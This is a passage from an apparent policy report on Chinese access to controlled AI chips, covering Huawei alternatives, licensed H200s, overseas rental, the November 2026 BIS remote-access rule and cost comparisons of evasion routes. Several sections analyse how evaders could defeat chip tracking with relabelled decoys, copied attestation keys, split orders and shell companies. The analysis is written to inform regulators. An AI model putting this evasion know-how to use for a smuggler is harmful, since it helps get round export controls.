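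Better software is the other reason to pay more for Nvidia chips. Huawei's CANN programming tools are years behind Nvidia's CUDA. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but the teams could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. In the route-cost formula, poor software lowers *k*, the useful computing power per chip. At the prices in the table, a 950DT remains cheaper than a smuggled H200 only if software problems reduce its relative performance by less than about a third. A 950PR would still be cheaper if it lost more than three-quarters of its relative performance, though its slow memory rules it out for many tasks.

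Rewriting software for a new chip is also largely a fixed cost. If the engineering cost a hypothetical $20 million, a company buying 1,000 Ascends would pay an extra $20,000 per chip, while DeepSeek would pay $125. Large companies can therefore switch to Huawei more easily, and smaller ones are left more dependent on Nvidia. The gap may narrow as Chinese developers find and fix CANN's weaknesses, but Epoch AI notes that they still choose Nvidia when they can.

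Supply is the main constraint, with software a close second for training. Increasing production of Huawei's Ascend chips would reduce smuggling, but lowering their price would have little effect because Huawei already sells all it can make.

### Licensed H200s

Chinese companies can also buy some American chips legally, including H200s under the January 2026 rule. According to Tang and Tran, the main conditions for a licence are that total shipments to China do not exceed half of those to US customers, that the chips pass through an American testing laboratory, where the government collects a 25% tariff, and that the seller identifies the final users, including remote users. Researchers estimated that the rule would allow sales of just under 1 million H200s. *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026) cites House committee records showing that, in the six months to May 2026, the Commerce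 Department cleared 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for sale to Chinese buyers.

Far fewer H200s have arrived. About 600,000 remain in Hong Kong because Beijing has not approved large-scale imports, two people told Reuters in November. Several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000. The Information reported in July that Beijing might approve fewer than 200,000 in total, and only for training. Tang and Tran mention reports that Beijing has tied some approvals to purchases of Chinese chips in a "70:30" ratio. Beijing wants to avoid depending on American technology and to preserve a market for Huawei and its rivals.

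The H200s in Hong Kong have about as much computing power as all the chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. If released, they would replace about a year and a half of smuggling at the 2025 rate. H200s and B300s now sell for similar prices per unit of computing power, which suggests that many buyers would accept either. Releasing the H200s could therefore also lower the price of smuggled Blackwell servers. The similarity in price may be partly chance, since the B300 was much cheaper by this measure a year ago. But issuing more US licences for H200s might not reduce smuggling at all, because Beijing decides how many of the chips enter China.

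Small numbers of H200s have already reached mainland China through intermediaries, according to the Reuters report. If a chip ends up with the customer named in the US licence, the importer has evaded China's restrictions but not US ones. If someone else gets it, the chip has been diverted, which is hard to detect because a ping does not reveal who is using it. As of February, Nvidia's location software also appeared to work only on Blackwell chips, which would exclude the H200. A licensed buyer who passes on its H200s is therefore unlikely to be checked and has no reason to pay for decoys.

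Chinese companies can also legally buy less powerful chips. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the export controls, for over $35 billion. At December's black-market price, the same money would buy about 94,000 B300s.

### What remains for smugglers to supply

Each of these sources reduces the demand for substitution. A company that buys an Ascend or a licensed H200 has less need for a smuggled chip. An untracked H100 from Malaysia still has to be smuggled, but buyers can choose it over a tracked chip that might need a stand-in. All three sources are limited in volume, and the prices of smuggled servers show that together they fall well short of what Chinese companies want.

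The shortage could get worse in 2027. Once the stockpiled HBM is gone, Huawei will have to rely on Chinese and smuggled memory or make more chips like the 950PR, whose memory is easier to obtain. CXMT's expansion will take time to produce finished chips. Epoch AI assumes five months between starting a memory wafer and completing an accelerator. If the Chip Security Act passes this month, its checks on new exports would start around the end of 2027. Chinese demand for smuggled chips might therefore be especially high just as those checks begin. Beijing could ease much of the shortage by letting in the H200s from Hong Kong.

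Tighter chip tracking could also encourage smuggling of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Reuters' sources say that Chinese chipmakers already buy HBM on the grey market for several times the price paid elsewhere. A loose memory stack cannot respond to a ping, and a smuggler who sells it to a Chinese chipmaker does not need to leave a substitute for a finished accelerator.

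## Renting computing power from abroad

A Chinese company can also use controlled chips through remote access, which means using them over a network while they stay in a permitted country. For example, a developer in Beijing can send data and programs to a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, where the chips train or run the model and return the results. The distance of about 4,500 km adds at least 45 ms to each exchange, a delay that hardly matters in a training run lasting weeks.

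A location check would find nothing wrong, because the chip is at its registered location. More precise pings and stronger identity binding would confirm this but not reveal who is using the chip. The regulator has to examine contracts, company ownership and logs of which customer used which machines to find that out.

### The legal position before November 2026

For years, US export law let a data centre in a third country rent Chinese companies chips that it could not have sold them. BIS said in a 2009 advisory opinion that its export rules did not cover cloud computing capacity, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

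There were a few exceptions. Avellar and Grunewald note that Americans may need a licence to help train an AI model if they know it will support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence in an arms-embargoed country. The January 2026 rule on H200 sales, published in the Federal Register, also requires licensed buyers to screen out unauthorised remote users.

Providers still can't be sure their old contracts are safe. Another law firm, Morrison Foerster, warns in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that BIS's new rule makes "contestable" assertions about the legal status of data centres that already served Chinese companies.

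### How much Chinese companies rent

The Wall Street Journal reported in November that giant data centres in Malaysia, from Johor to Senawang, had become a key source of Nvidia computing power for China's leading AI companies. Parekh (2026) summarises the report in *AI: Threading the US/China Needle, Without Jensen* and argues that Washington mostly chose this system, and for good reasons. Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company suspected of diverting chips, also rents out computing power. Its deals with Nvidia reportedly came to $12 billion, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). Regulators find it hard to separate rental from diversion in cases like this because a company with a real rental business has an innocent reason to buy chips in bulk.

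The total is uncertain, and BIS did not quantify it when it announced the rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). The best available clue is an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reported in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), that customers and providers have delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business since the rule came out. At the US price of about $63,000 a year for a B300, that sum would rent about 200,000 of them for one year or 67,000 for three. The 67,000 chips have the computing power of about 230,000 H100s, roughly a third of Epoch AI's median estimate for all the chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. This conversion is rough because some of the lost business may have nothing to do with China and prices in Malaysia may differ from American ones.

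### What the November rule requires

BIS published an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on 19 November 2026, and it took effect the same day. "Interim final" means the rule applies while BIS collects comments, which are due by 19 January 2027.

Its main provision requires anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips to get a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that supplies a "significant volume" of computing power to certain foreign companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The requirement applies wherever the data centre is, and BIS will review applications case by case.

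The rule controls the supply of chips to the data centre, so it is narrower than AIAIAI.FYI's description of it as treating remote access as an export. Wiley notes that it doesn't entirely overturn BIS's earlier position on cloud computing. A separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS explicit power over remote access itself. It has passed the House, according to Patel and colleagues (2026) in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*.

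The rule also covers chips already abroad. If a data centre starts supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies after it receives its chips, its owner or operator, or whoever makes the transfer, must get a licence. Data centres that were already doing so before the rule was published have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious for providers that want to buy the next generation of chips, but it would do little to deter one that has stopped expanding.

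Data centres and exporters must investigate whether anyone in an arms-embargoed country or Macau directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. Morrison Foerster says the usual exemption for foreign products with little American content does not apply, so putting a chip in a foreign-made server doesn't exempt it from the rule.

"Commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose products for online shoppers or videos for social media users, are exempt because BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. But the same GPUs can be used to recommend videos or train a language model, and a company such as ByteDance needs to do both. A provider would have to know what its customer runs to be sure the exemption applies.

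A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries. Buyers with US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if the supplier files reports, which *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes as monthly. The exemption covers only this country-based requirement. An American cloud company in Malaysia can therefore import chips without this licence, but its supplier would still need a licence if it knew the company would rent a significant amount of computing power to Chinese customers.

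BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, tighter licensing and a lower status in the export control system.

### The threshold for "significant"

The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The threshold is therefore

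12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s,

or about 95 servers with eight GPUs each. If a B300 counts as 3.4 H100s, the threshold is about 220 B300s, or 28 servers, which would cost about $14 million a year to rent at the US price. This is small by the standards of a leading AI developer. The Huawei chips that DeepSeek reportedly plans to install in Inner Mongolia would have more than 100 times as much computing power.

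The threshold applies to a single data centre or to a group of "linked" data centres, which Morrison Foerster describes as sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The threshold does not appear to limit how much one customer can rent in total from unconnected data centres.

### Splitting orders and hiding the customer

A Chinese company could therefore rent 700 H100s from each of several providers without causing any of them to need a licence, as long as they had few other Chinese customers. It would need about 140 such contracts to obtain the equivalent of 100,000 H100s. Finding that many providers would be difficult, but using their chips together to train one large model would be harder. Thousands of chips would have to exchange results constantly, and connecting the data centres closely enough for this would probably make them "linked". Answering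 users' requests is much easier to split, because each site can run its own copy of the model. The threshold is therefore a much stronger barrier to training than to everyday use. This fits SemiAnalysis's prediction, reported by AIAIAI.FYI, that Chinese developers will train models in China and run them abroad.

A company that wants thousands of chips in one place has to hide who it is. It could set up a company in Singapore to rent them, with a local director and a nominal owner who has no visible connection to China. This would be illegal because the rule covers "indirect" access, but the provider would first have to discover the connection.

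Avellar and Grunewald propose more thorough customer checks, in which a provider or auditor collects the names of owners, executives and large shareholders and screens them against government lists. They rate these checks as moderately effective. Screening software can miss a hidden owner if its data is incomplete, and a check done before the contract is signed won't detect a later change of ownership. Avellar and Grunewald are less hopeful about comparing a customer's declared use with its line of business, since a determined evader can create or buy a company whose business would explain heavy use of AI chips.

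Setting up the shell company adds little to the rent. If it cost $1 million and the company rented 1,000 B300s for a year, it would add 11 cents to the hourly price of each chip. The provider's risk matters more. Suppose a provider knowingly rents 1,000 B300s to a disguised Chinese customer, with a 20% chance each year of being discovered and losing $200 million in business (these figures are invented). It would need an extra $40,000 per chip each year to cover the expected loss, which would raise the rent from the US price of $7.19 an hour to about $11.76. An honest provider deceived by the customer wouldn't charge this premium, because it wouldn't know about the risk. Good customer checks therefore raise the price of evasion partly by forcing the evader to find a willing provider.

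### Auditing the computing power provided

Avellar and Grunewald also suggest auditing how much computing power each customer receives. Twice a year, the provider would report each customer's total, calculated by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed they reached and the time they ran. An auditor would compare these totals with allocation logs and bills.

This method needs adjustment to enforce the November rule, which limits the computing capacity available at one time rather than the amount of work done over a period. A customer who used 3,000 H100s for one month and none for the next five would average 500 over the six months, well below the threshold of 760. An auditor would have to look for the highest number of chips allocated to Chinese customers on any day. The records would also need to cover several providers, because none of them can see what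 a customer rents elsewhere. Avellar and Grunewald recommend an information-sharing system like the one banks use to detect fraud.

A provider that is part of the scheme can falsify its records. Location tracking could help the auditor a little. If the register shows 10,000 chips at a site and the provider can account for customers on only 6,000 of them, the auditor can ask about the other 4,000. The provider could invent customers for those chips, so the auditor would also need to check that the customers are real and use what they pay for.

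BIS is badly placed to do this work itself. It already lacked the resources to check exports, and it now has to review licences for data centres anywhere in the world, as well as most shipments to five countries. BIS also acknowledges in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule that BIS has to enforce.

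Foreign governments could help, but their interests differ from Washington's. AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026) reports a statement in which Singapore's ministries say they do not condone companies using their association with Singapore to violate other countries' export controls. However, the ministries promise action against companies that break Singapore's own laws. They are also asking Washington how Singaporean companies can keep their access to chips.

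### Early effects and remaining gaps

Private companies have reacted faster than BIS could. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and that Dell and Super Micro told customers there that they could not deliver existing orders. Banks have reportedly paused related loans. This suggests that the rule has already made large-scale renting much harder, although the new licence requirement for the four countries probably explains many of the halted shipments. Companies may also become less cautious once they learn how BIS treats applications.

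Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. The November rule leaves this gap because it applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, and a chip that never leaves the United States does not trigger it. But US courts and inspectors can easily reach an American site, so it is a poor choice for a company with something to hide.

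Providers could also fill their data centres with non-US accelerators. These are unlikely to replace much Nvidia capacity soon, because Huawei can't meet demand even in China. Foreign-brand chips may also still fall under US law. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS has kept the worldwide reach of its foreign direct product rule, which can extend US controls to foreign-made chips that depend on American technology.

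### Renting compared with owning a diverted chip

Renting is now cheaper than buying a smuggled server, but it probably wasn't a year ago. Spreading the price of a B300 server over its working life gives the cost of owning each chip per hour, which we can compare with the US rental price of $7.19:

| Price of a smuggled server | Cost per chip-hour over three years | Cost per chip-hour over five years |
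|---|---|---|
| $570,000 (around December 2025) | $2.71 | $1.63 |
| $1.1 million (June 2026) | $5.23 | $3.14 |
| $3 million (December 2026) | $14.27 | $8.56 |

These figures assume that the chips run all the time and have no resale value. They also leave out electricity, buildings and repairs, which the rent normally includes. Rents may have been different a year ago, but they would have had to be less than half what they are now to match the price of a server that lasted three years. Chinese companies must therefore have had reasons other than price to rent, the most obvious being that renting was legal and available on a large scale.

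At December's prices, renting illegally could still be cheaper than owning a smuggled chip. In the invented example, the provider's risk raised the rent to $11.76, below the $14.27 cost of owning a smuggled chip for three years. The chance of discovery would have to reach about 31% a year before owning became cheaper. For a buyer who expected to use the chips for five years, that threshold would be about 6%.

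Owning chips is more secret than renting them once the chips have arrived. The seller and the smugglers know about the deal, but nobody outside China has to know what the chips are doing. A cloud provider receives monthly payments and keeps records of its customer's use, which an auditor or prosecutor could later obtain. A shell company hides the customer's name, but the longer the contract lasts, the more chances someone has to link the company to the customer.

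A renter also has to put its training data and finished model on someone else's machines, in a country where a court could order the provider to hand over both. Encryption reduces this risk, and the remaining risk may be acceptable for a commercial chatbot. A military laboratory would have much stronger reasons to keep its work on its own chips.

The greatest difference is that renters can be cut off. A provider can close an account in minutes, and any provider that fails to get a licence by 17 February may have to do so to protect its future supply of chips. A Chinese company could lose access halfway through training a model. The United States cannot easily take back a server already running in Shanghai, though its owner may struggle to get repairs and spare parts. The November rule has made this difference more important, because renters could now lose access even if their provider wants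 to keep them.

### Signs of a return to smuggling

The rule could push buyers back to smuggling, or they could use Huawei chips, rent below the threshold or train smaller models. The price of smuggled servers won't by itself show whether buyers have returned to smuggling, because it rises both when former renters enter the market and when enforcement reduces supply. The number of smuggled chips would help to distinguish the two, since it should rise if new demand is the main cause and fall if reduced supply is. So far, the near-absence of B300s for sale in Shenzhen points to a fall in supply.

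Trade records offer one way to estimate the amount of smuggling. Nanos and colleagues report that China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan records to China. Much of the gap exists because China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records the first country it was shipped to. Some of these servers are ordinary ones that need no licence, but those coming through Malaysia and Indonesia have an average value of $350,000 to $450,000, which suggests they are AI servers. Nanos and colleagues estimate that the suspicious trade was worth at least about $11 billion in 2026. A rise in this total after February 2027 would be evidence that former renters had turned to smuggling. A rise in shipments through Vietnam alone would be weaker evidence, because smugglers may just be avoiding the five countries that now need licences.

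The best evidence would come from the data centres that lose their Chinese customers. BIS could compare where the chips are six months later at those that receive licences and those that don't. If many more chips disappeared from the second group, the rule would be the likely cause. BIS could start with the thousands of B300s that operators are already trying to sell.

A tracking regime would make that comparison easier. Unlike chips diverted in transit, chips in a working data centre could have months of regular replies on record. If they stopped replying soon after a Chinese tenant left, the regulator would have a precise date and a known owner to question. An operator who wanted to sell those chips to a smuggler would therefore have more reason than most to leave behind a substitute that could keep replying.

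## At what stage substitution becomes the cheapest route

What the regulator can do is a better guide to the cheapest evasion route than the age of the tracking regime, because a regime can be years old and still depend on paperwork. The five stages in this table are this report's own way of comparing the routes, and neither BIS nor the policy literature uses them.

| Stage | What the regulator can do |
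|---|---|
| Papers | Check licences, end-use statements and shipping records |
| Inspections | Also visit some sites, count chips and read serial numbers |
| Pings | Also receive attested replies from newly exported chips, but without acting when a chip is silent |
| Follow-up | Track most new chips and investigate every silent one |
| Closure | Also keep Chinese companies from most remote computing and most older untracked chips |

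A real regime can acquire parts of a later stage before it finishes an earlier one.

### The United States in December 2026

The United States is at the inspection stage. BIS visits a limited number of sites, and Nvidia says it will continue its own "post-shipment verifications", according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026).

A small part of the ping stage is also in place. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence uses server data and communication delays to check whether chips are where they should be (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). But the software covers few GPUs so far, and Nvidia has given no start date for its new requirement (Voltgrid News, *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs*, 2026).

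Congress may soon go further. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed adding the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed. But passing the Chip Security Act would not necessarily move the US to the ping stage, because Commerce could require inventory monitoring instead of location tracking.

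BIS's November rule on remote access belongs to the closure stage, so Washington has started to close a route around tracking before most chips are tracked. The rule pushes some Chinese demand toward smuggled chips while inspectors still rely mainly on labels, the easiest identifier to fake.

### Ranking the routes

The next table gives a rough comparison at current prices. It spreads each chip's price over three years of constant use and divides the result by the chip's theoretical computing power. Only the rental figures include electricity and buildings.

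| Route | Cost per H100-equivalent hour | Evidence on volume | Main risk to the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C | $0.78 | Huawei will make about 880,000 H100-equivalents of all Ascends in 2026, too few to meet demand | Weak software |
| Rented B300, at the US price | $2.11 | The November rule disrupted business worth very roughly 230,000 H100-equivalents | Losing access |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | $2.84 | Included in Huawei's total above | Weak software |
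| Smuggled B300 | $4.20 | Smugglers moved about 660,000 H100-equivalents of all models in 2024 and 2025 | Seizure before delivery |
| H200 bought in China | $4.26 | China had about 2 million H100-equivalents of all chips at the end of 2025, few of them for sale | Fraud or a faulty chip |

The following table ranks the routes at each stage by cost, including expected losses, with 1 the cheapest. Each cell also gives the volume available and the risk to the evader. An asterisk marks a cell based on judgement. The ranks apply if current shortages continue, and those for identity transplants are for a buyer of several thousand chips.

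| Route | Papers | Inspections | Pings | Follow-up | Closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese accelerators | 1, medium, low* | 1, medium, low | 1, medium, low* | 1, medium, low* | 1, medium, low* |
| Renting abroad | 2, large, low* | 2, medium, medium | 2, medium, medium* | 2, medium, medium* | 4, small, high* |
| Older untracked chips | Same as plain smuggling* | Same as plain smuggling* | 3, large, medium* | 3, medium, medium* | 3, small, medium* |
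| Plain smuggling of new chips | 3, large, low* | 4, large, medium* | 5, large, medium* | 5, medium, high* | 5, medium, high* |
| Smuggling with a relabelled decoy | 4, large, low* | 3, medium, medium* | 4, medium, medium* | 6, small, high* | 6, small, high* |
| Smuggling with an identity transplant | 5, small, low* | 5, small, medium* | 6, small, medium* | 4, medium, medium* | 2, medium, medium* |
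| Weakest link | The buyer's declaration* | The label* | Tolerated silence* | Older chips and renting* | The chip's secret key* |

All but two cells have an asterisk because no country has yet implemented the later stages for AI chips and nobody has published the cost of an identity transplant. Chinese accelerators rank first throughout, but there aren't enough of them to meet demand, so buyers use the other routes for the rest.

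The route-cost formula suggests that relabelled decoys should become worthwhile as soon as inspections begin, and that attestation should then remove their advantage. Identity transplants should become worthwhile only late, for large buyers, once regulators punish silence and other routes are full or closed. The evidence broadly supports this order, but the timing is less simple than the formula suggests.

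### Decoys pay when a failed inspection has consequences

At the papers stage, an evader doesn't need a decoy because nobody visits to inspect the chips. Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of document checks as low, since documents can be forged and owners can hide behind complex company structures. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million reached Russia in six months through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

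Closer checks of the buyer's history can also fail. According to a Financial Times investigation summarised in iNews24's *美가 막은 엔비디아 AI칩, 어떻게 中으로 흘러갔나* (2026), Nvidia asks large buyers for at least three years of company records and proof that most of their owners and executives are not Chinese nationals. Megaspeed was reportedly built on the foreign arm of a Chinese games company.

Once inspections begin, a decoy costs little compared with the profit it could protect. A smuggler now makes about $300,000 on each B300 before other costs. If being caught meant losing one future chip for every chip diverted, a $5,000 dummy would need to lower the probability of detection by less than two percentage points to pay for itself.

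But this assumes that getting caught stops the supply. In late 2024, BIS found boxed, uninstalled chips at a Megaspeed site in Malaysia and saw them as a sign of possible diversion. Over the year from December 2024, a Malaysian affiliate of Megaspeed still imported $4.6 billion of products from a single supplier. Megaspeed denies smuggling. Whether or not any chips were diverted, the inspection did not stop deliveries, and a smuggler in that position would gain little from a decoy. In the Super Micro case, by contrast, the dummies allegedly appeared when an audit threatened to end the supply.

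Label-level substitution becomes worthwhile once a buyer can lose its supplier by failing an inspection. That point may come long after the first inspection. Decoys help only against checks at the declared site. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) cites a Reuters report that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in some high-risk shipments. A tracker hidden with the real chips would reveal the diversion however convincing the decoys were.

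### Attestation works only if someone acts on silence

Decoys remain useful during the ping stage as long as the regulator allows chips to go without responding, because an owner can claim that the missing chips are in storage and show an inspector boxes of relabelled replicas. Decoys lose their advantage only when inspectors make owners switch the chips on and authenticate them.

Copying keys would waste money at this stage because a smuggler can keep the diverted chip offline without the regulator responding.

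Nvidia could change this before the government does. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that cloud providers there must join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. If Nvidia also withheld new chips from partners whose existing chips stopped responding, those companies would effectively be at the follow-up stage, even if BIS was still checking labels elsewhere. A sales executive whose company has a hub in Malaysia told Martin that it would adopt Fleet Intelligence if doing so helped its customers get approval to buy GPUs. That is reasonable for an honest company, but a dishonest one would have the same incentive to produce a good record of replies.

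### Transplants could pay for smaller buyers during a shortage

In the earlier invented example, a transplant method that cost $20 million to develop paid off from about 1,053 chips upward. That assumed a loss of $60,000 for each chip detected. If the loss is instead $300,000, in line with the current markup on a B300, the threshold is much lower:

| Cost of developing the method | Break-even chips at a $60,000 loss | Break-even chips at a $300,000 loss |
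|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 1,053 | 195 |
| $100 million | 5,264 | 971 |
| $500 million | 26,316 | 4,855 |

As before, these figures assume that each transplant costs $2,000 and reduces the probability of detection from 50% to 15%. A "large" buyer could therefore have anywhere from a few hundred chips to tens of thousands, depending on how hard the key is to extract and how severe the shortage is. Both could change before regulators start to follow up on missing responses.

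Even at the follow-up stage, most buyers would try older chips and rented computing power first. On the growth figures used earlier, if tracking of new exports began at the end of 2027 and all new computing power entered the regime, untracked chips would still make up 6% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2030. If a fifth of new computing power escaped tracking, the share would be 25%. The closure stage is therefore unlikely before about 2030, unless regulators enrol many older chips through firmware updates.

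### A state-backed buyer that needs 100,000 chips

Suppose the buyer wants 100,000 B300s, which would fill 12,500 servers. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reports prices of up to $3.4 million a server, five to six times the US price, which implies a US price of roughly $570,000 to $680,000. The servers would cost $7 billion to $8.5 billion at the US price, but $37.5 billion at the usual Chinese asking price of $3 million. The buyer could afford to set up its own smuggling network with the difference of about $30 billion.

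The order would equal more than a third of the 280,000 chips that Epoch AI estimates smugglers moved into China in 2025. Before the follow-up stage, the buyer would probably spread its purchases across many front companies and use dummies only where a supplier's audit threatened future deliveries.

Once regulators followed up on silence, transplants would look cheap. Even a $500 million development programme would add only $5,000 per chip. The harder problem would be hiding 100,000 missing chips from physical checks. Suppose that BIS tracks 2 million chips and asks owners to send in 100 of them each year, chosen at random. If the owners of missing chips can't produce a convincing replacement, the chance of finding at least one is:

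| Missing chips | Chance of finding at least one in a year |
|---|---|
| 500 | 2.5% |
| 5,000 | 22% |
| 100,000 | 99.4% |

A large buyer can spread the cost of copying keys over more chips, but it is much more likely to be caught by random checks. Its declared sites would also draw suspiciously little power. A B300 uses more than a kilowatt at full load, so 100,000 of them should draw over 100 megawatts, far more than simple devices that only answer pings would.

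A state-backed buyer may also have the best alternatives. The 100,000 B300s would have about as much computing power as 39% of Huawei's 2026 output or 57% of the 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong. Beijing could direct Huawei's chips to a favoured laboratory or release H200s for it. The organisations most capable of extracting keys may therefore have less need to do so than ordinary companies. They would be more likely to try if they needed Nvidia's software for training or specifically wanted Blackwell chips.

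Giving a state-backed laboratory priority would also leave fewer chips for everyone else. Commercial companies would have more reason to buy from smugglers, even if the state did not.

### A broker that moves 500 chips

Five hundred B300s fill about 63 servers. The broker would pay about $38 million for the servers, at $600,000 each, and could sell them in China for about $190 million.

If the broker uses a front company set up for a single deal, it has little future supply to lose. Plain smuggling is probably its best choice through the ping stage, because the company can disappear before an inspector visits. But an established reseller may want to buy from the same supplier next year, so it has good reason to pay for decoys once the supplier starts to audit.

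At the follow-up stage, both would probably switch to older chips. Five hundred used H200s should be much easier to find than 100,000, and the broker would not need to supply substitute devices to respond in their place.

At the closure stage, the broker might have to pay for transplants or leave the business. It could not realistically develop a method itself. On the figures above, however, a reseller with a $300,000 loss at stake would gain by paying a laboratory up to about $103,000 per chip, on top of the $2,000 transplant cost. The front company would pay less because it has less to lose. A market for transplants would therefore depend on resellers that want to stay in business, which are also the companies regulators can most easily penalise.

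### A buyer that can rent lawfully

A small Chinese company can still rent up to about 220 B300s from a data centre without triggering the November rule's licence requirement, if the data centre has few other Chinese customers. Renting 200 B300s at the US price would cost about $12.6 million a year, while the 25 smuggled servers needed to replace them would cost $75 million. The company has no financial reason to use smuggled chips, with or without a stand-in, unless it expects to lose access or needs unusual secrecy.

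Rental prices suggest that the rule has cut off larger customers. Rents for B300s inside China have risen by almost 10% since mid-November, according to 方, while the US rental price fell from $7.72 an hour in October to $7.19 in late November. Stan reports that Asian data centres are trying to rent their spare capacity to American customers. Some of the companies that had planned to use that capacity no longer can.

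A Chinese company could also own chips through a foreign company. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* identified at least two Nvidia customers in California with Chinese owners. As with renting, a location check would not reveal this. To limit Chinese business among foreign cloud providers, Nvidia has reportedly required at least 51% of their revenue to come from outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). That could reduce rentals to Chinese companies, but it wouldn't reveal the true owner of a customer that claims to be American.

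If Congress or BIS restricted small rentals too, some of these buyers would turn to smugglers. Each would need few chips, but together they could provide steady business for brokers.

### What could make transplants pay earlier

The most obvious risk is that someone finds a cheap way to extract keys and shares it. If 20 brokers with 100 chips each split a $20 million development cost, each would pay $10,000 per chip instead of $200,000 alone. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) identify protecting the private key as the main security problem for remote location checks, and expect chips to need better protection against tampering. They assume attacks by well-resourced states, but a state's method could spread to brokers through sale, theft or former employees.

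Leaked keys would make substitution even cheaper, because an evader who bought a stolen key would need no extraction laboratory. One theft from a manufacturer could expose the keys to many chips. With almost no development cost, even a broker with ten chips might find a transplant worthwhile. The manufacturer might not know which keys had leaked until two devices used the same one.

A corrupt insider could also steal keys. More simply, an employee who maintains the register could record a missing chip as scrapped, or as transferred to a warehouse that nobody plans to visit. Smugglers make about $300 million on 1,000 B300s at current prices, so they could offer a very large bribe. Avellar and Grunewald also warn that an adversary who controls landmark servers could falsify their measured travel times. A diverted chip could then answer with its own key, without a stand-in.

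Even if keys were cheap to extract, they would have little value while regulators tolerated chips that didn't report. Once regulators began following up on those chips, cheap keys could make transplants attractive, including to companies that would otherwise have bought older chips. A regulator that plans to punish failures to report should therefore first find out how well the keys are protected.

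### What could keep transplants from ever paying

Abundant Chinese chips would remove much of the demand. Chinese manufacturers held 41% of China's market for AI accelerator servers in 2025, according to *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026). 方 cites a Reuters report that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are moving parts of their 2027 hardware budgets to domestic chips. But this spending won't increase the supply of those chips while memory remains scarce.

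A change in US policy could have a faster effect. President Trump has said the United States might allow Blackwell sales to China in two to three years, once newer chips are available. One of the bills now heading for the defence package would ban such sales for at least 18 months, until about mid-2028. If sales began soon afterward, Chinese companies could buy Blackwells legally before the closure stage. Smugglers would then turn to newer chips, but the shortage might be less severe and the markups lower.

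The tracking regime might also never get past the ping stage. BIS would need cooperation from foreign governments and enough staff to investigate every silent chip. If it lacked either, plain smuggling would still work and evaders would have no reason to pay for transplants, so the absence of transplants would be a sign of weak enforcement rather than secure keys.

### Signs that evaders are turning to substitution

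Regulators could look for several signs, most of which also have innocent explanations:

- Owners keep an unusual share of new servers in boxes, or often ask to postpone inspections. This could point to relabelled decoys, though construction delays can also leave servers in storage.
- Dead GPUs and empty server casings start to sell for more than their parts are worth. Demand from repair shops could have the same effect.
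- Chips answer every ping but do almost no work, or their site uses much less electricity than it should. A new data centre may simply be waiting for customers.
- Owners fail to return particular chips on request, even though those chips keep answering remotely.
- One chip's identity answers from two places that are too far apart. A mistake in the register is possible, but this is the most direct sign of a copied key.
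- Fewer chips fall silent while trade records still suggest as much smuggling as before. If smuggling had really declined, both should fall.

Evidence from Chinese AI models could help with the last comparison. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found traces of Blackwell chips in such models. If these traces became more common while the register listed few Blackwells as missing, regulators would have reason to test whether the chips responding are genuine. They would first need to rule out rented chips, which could leave the same traces.

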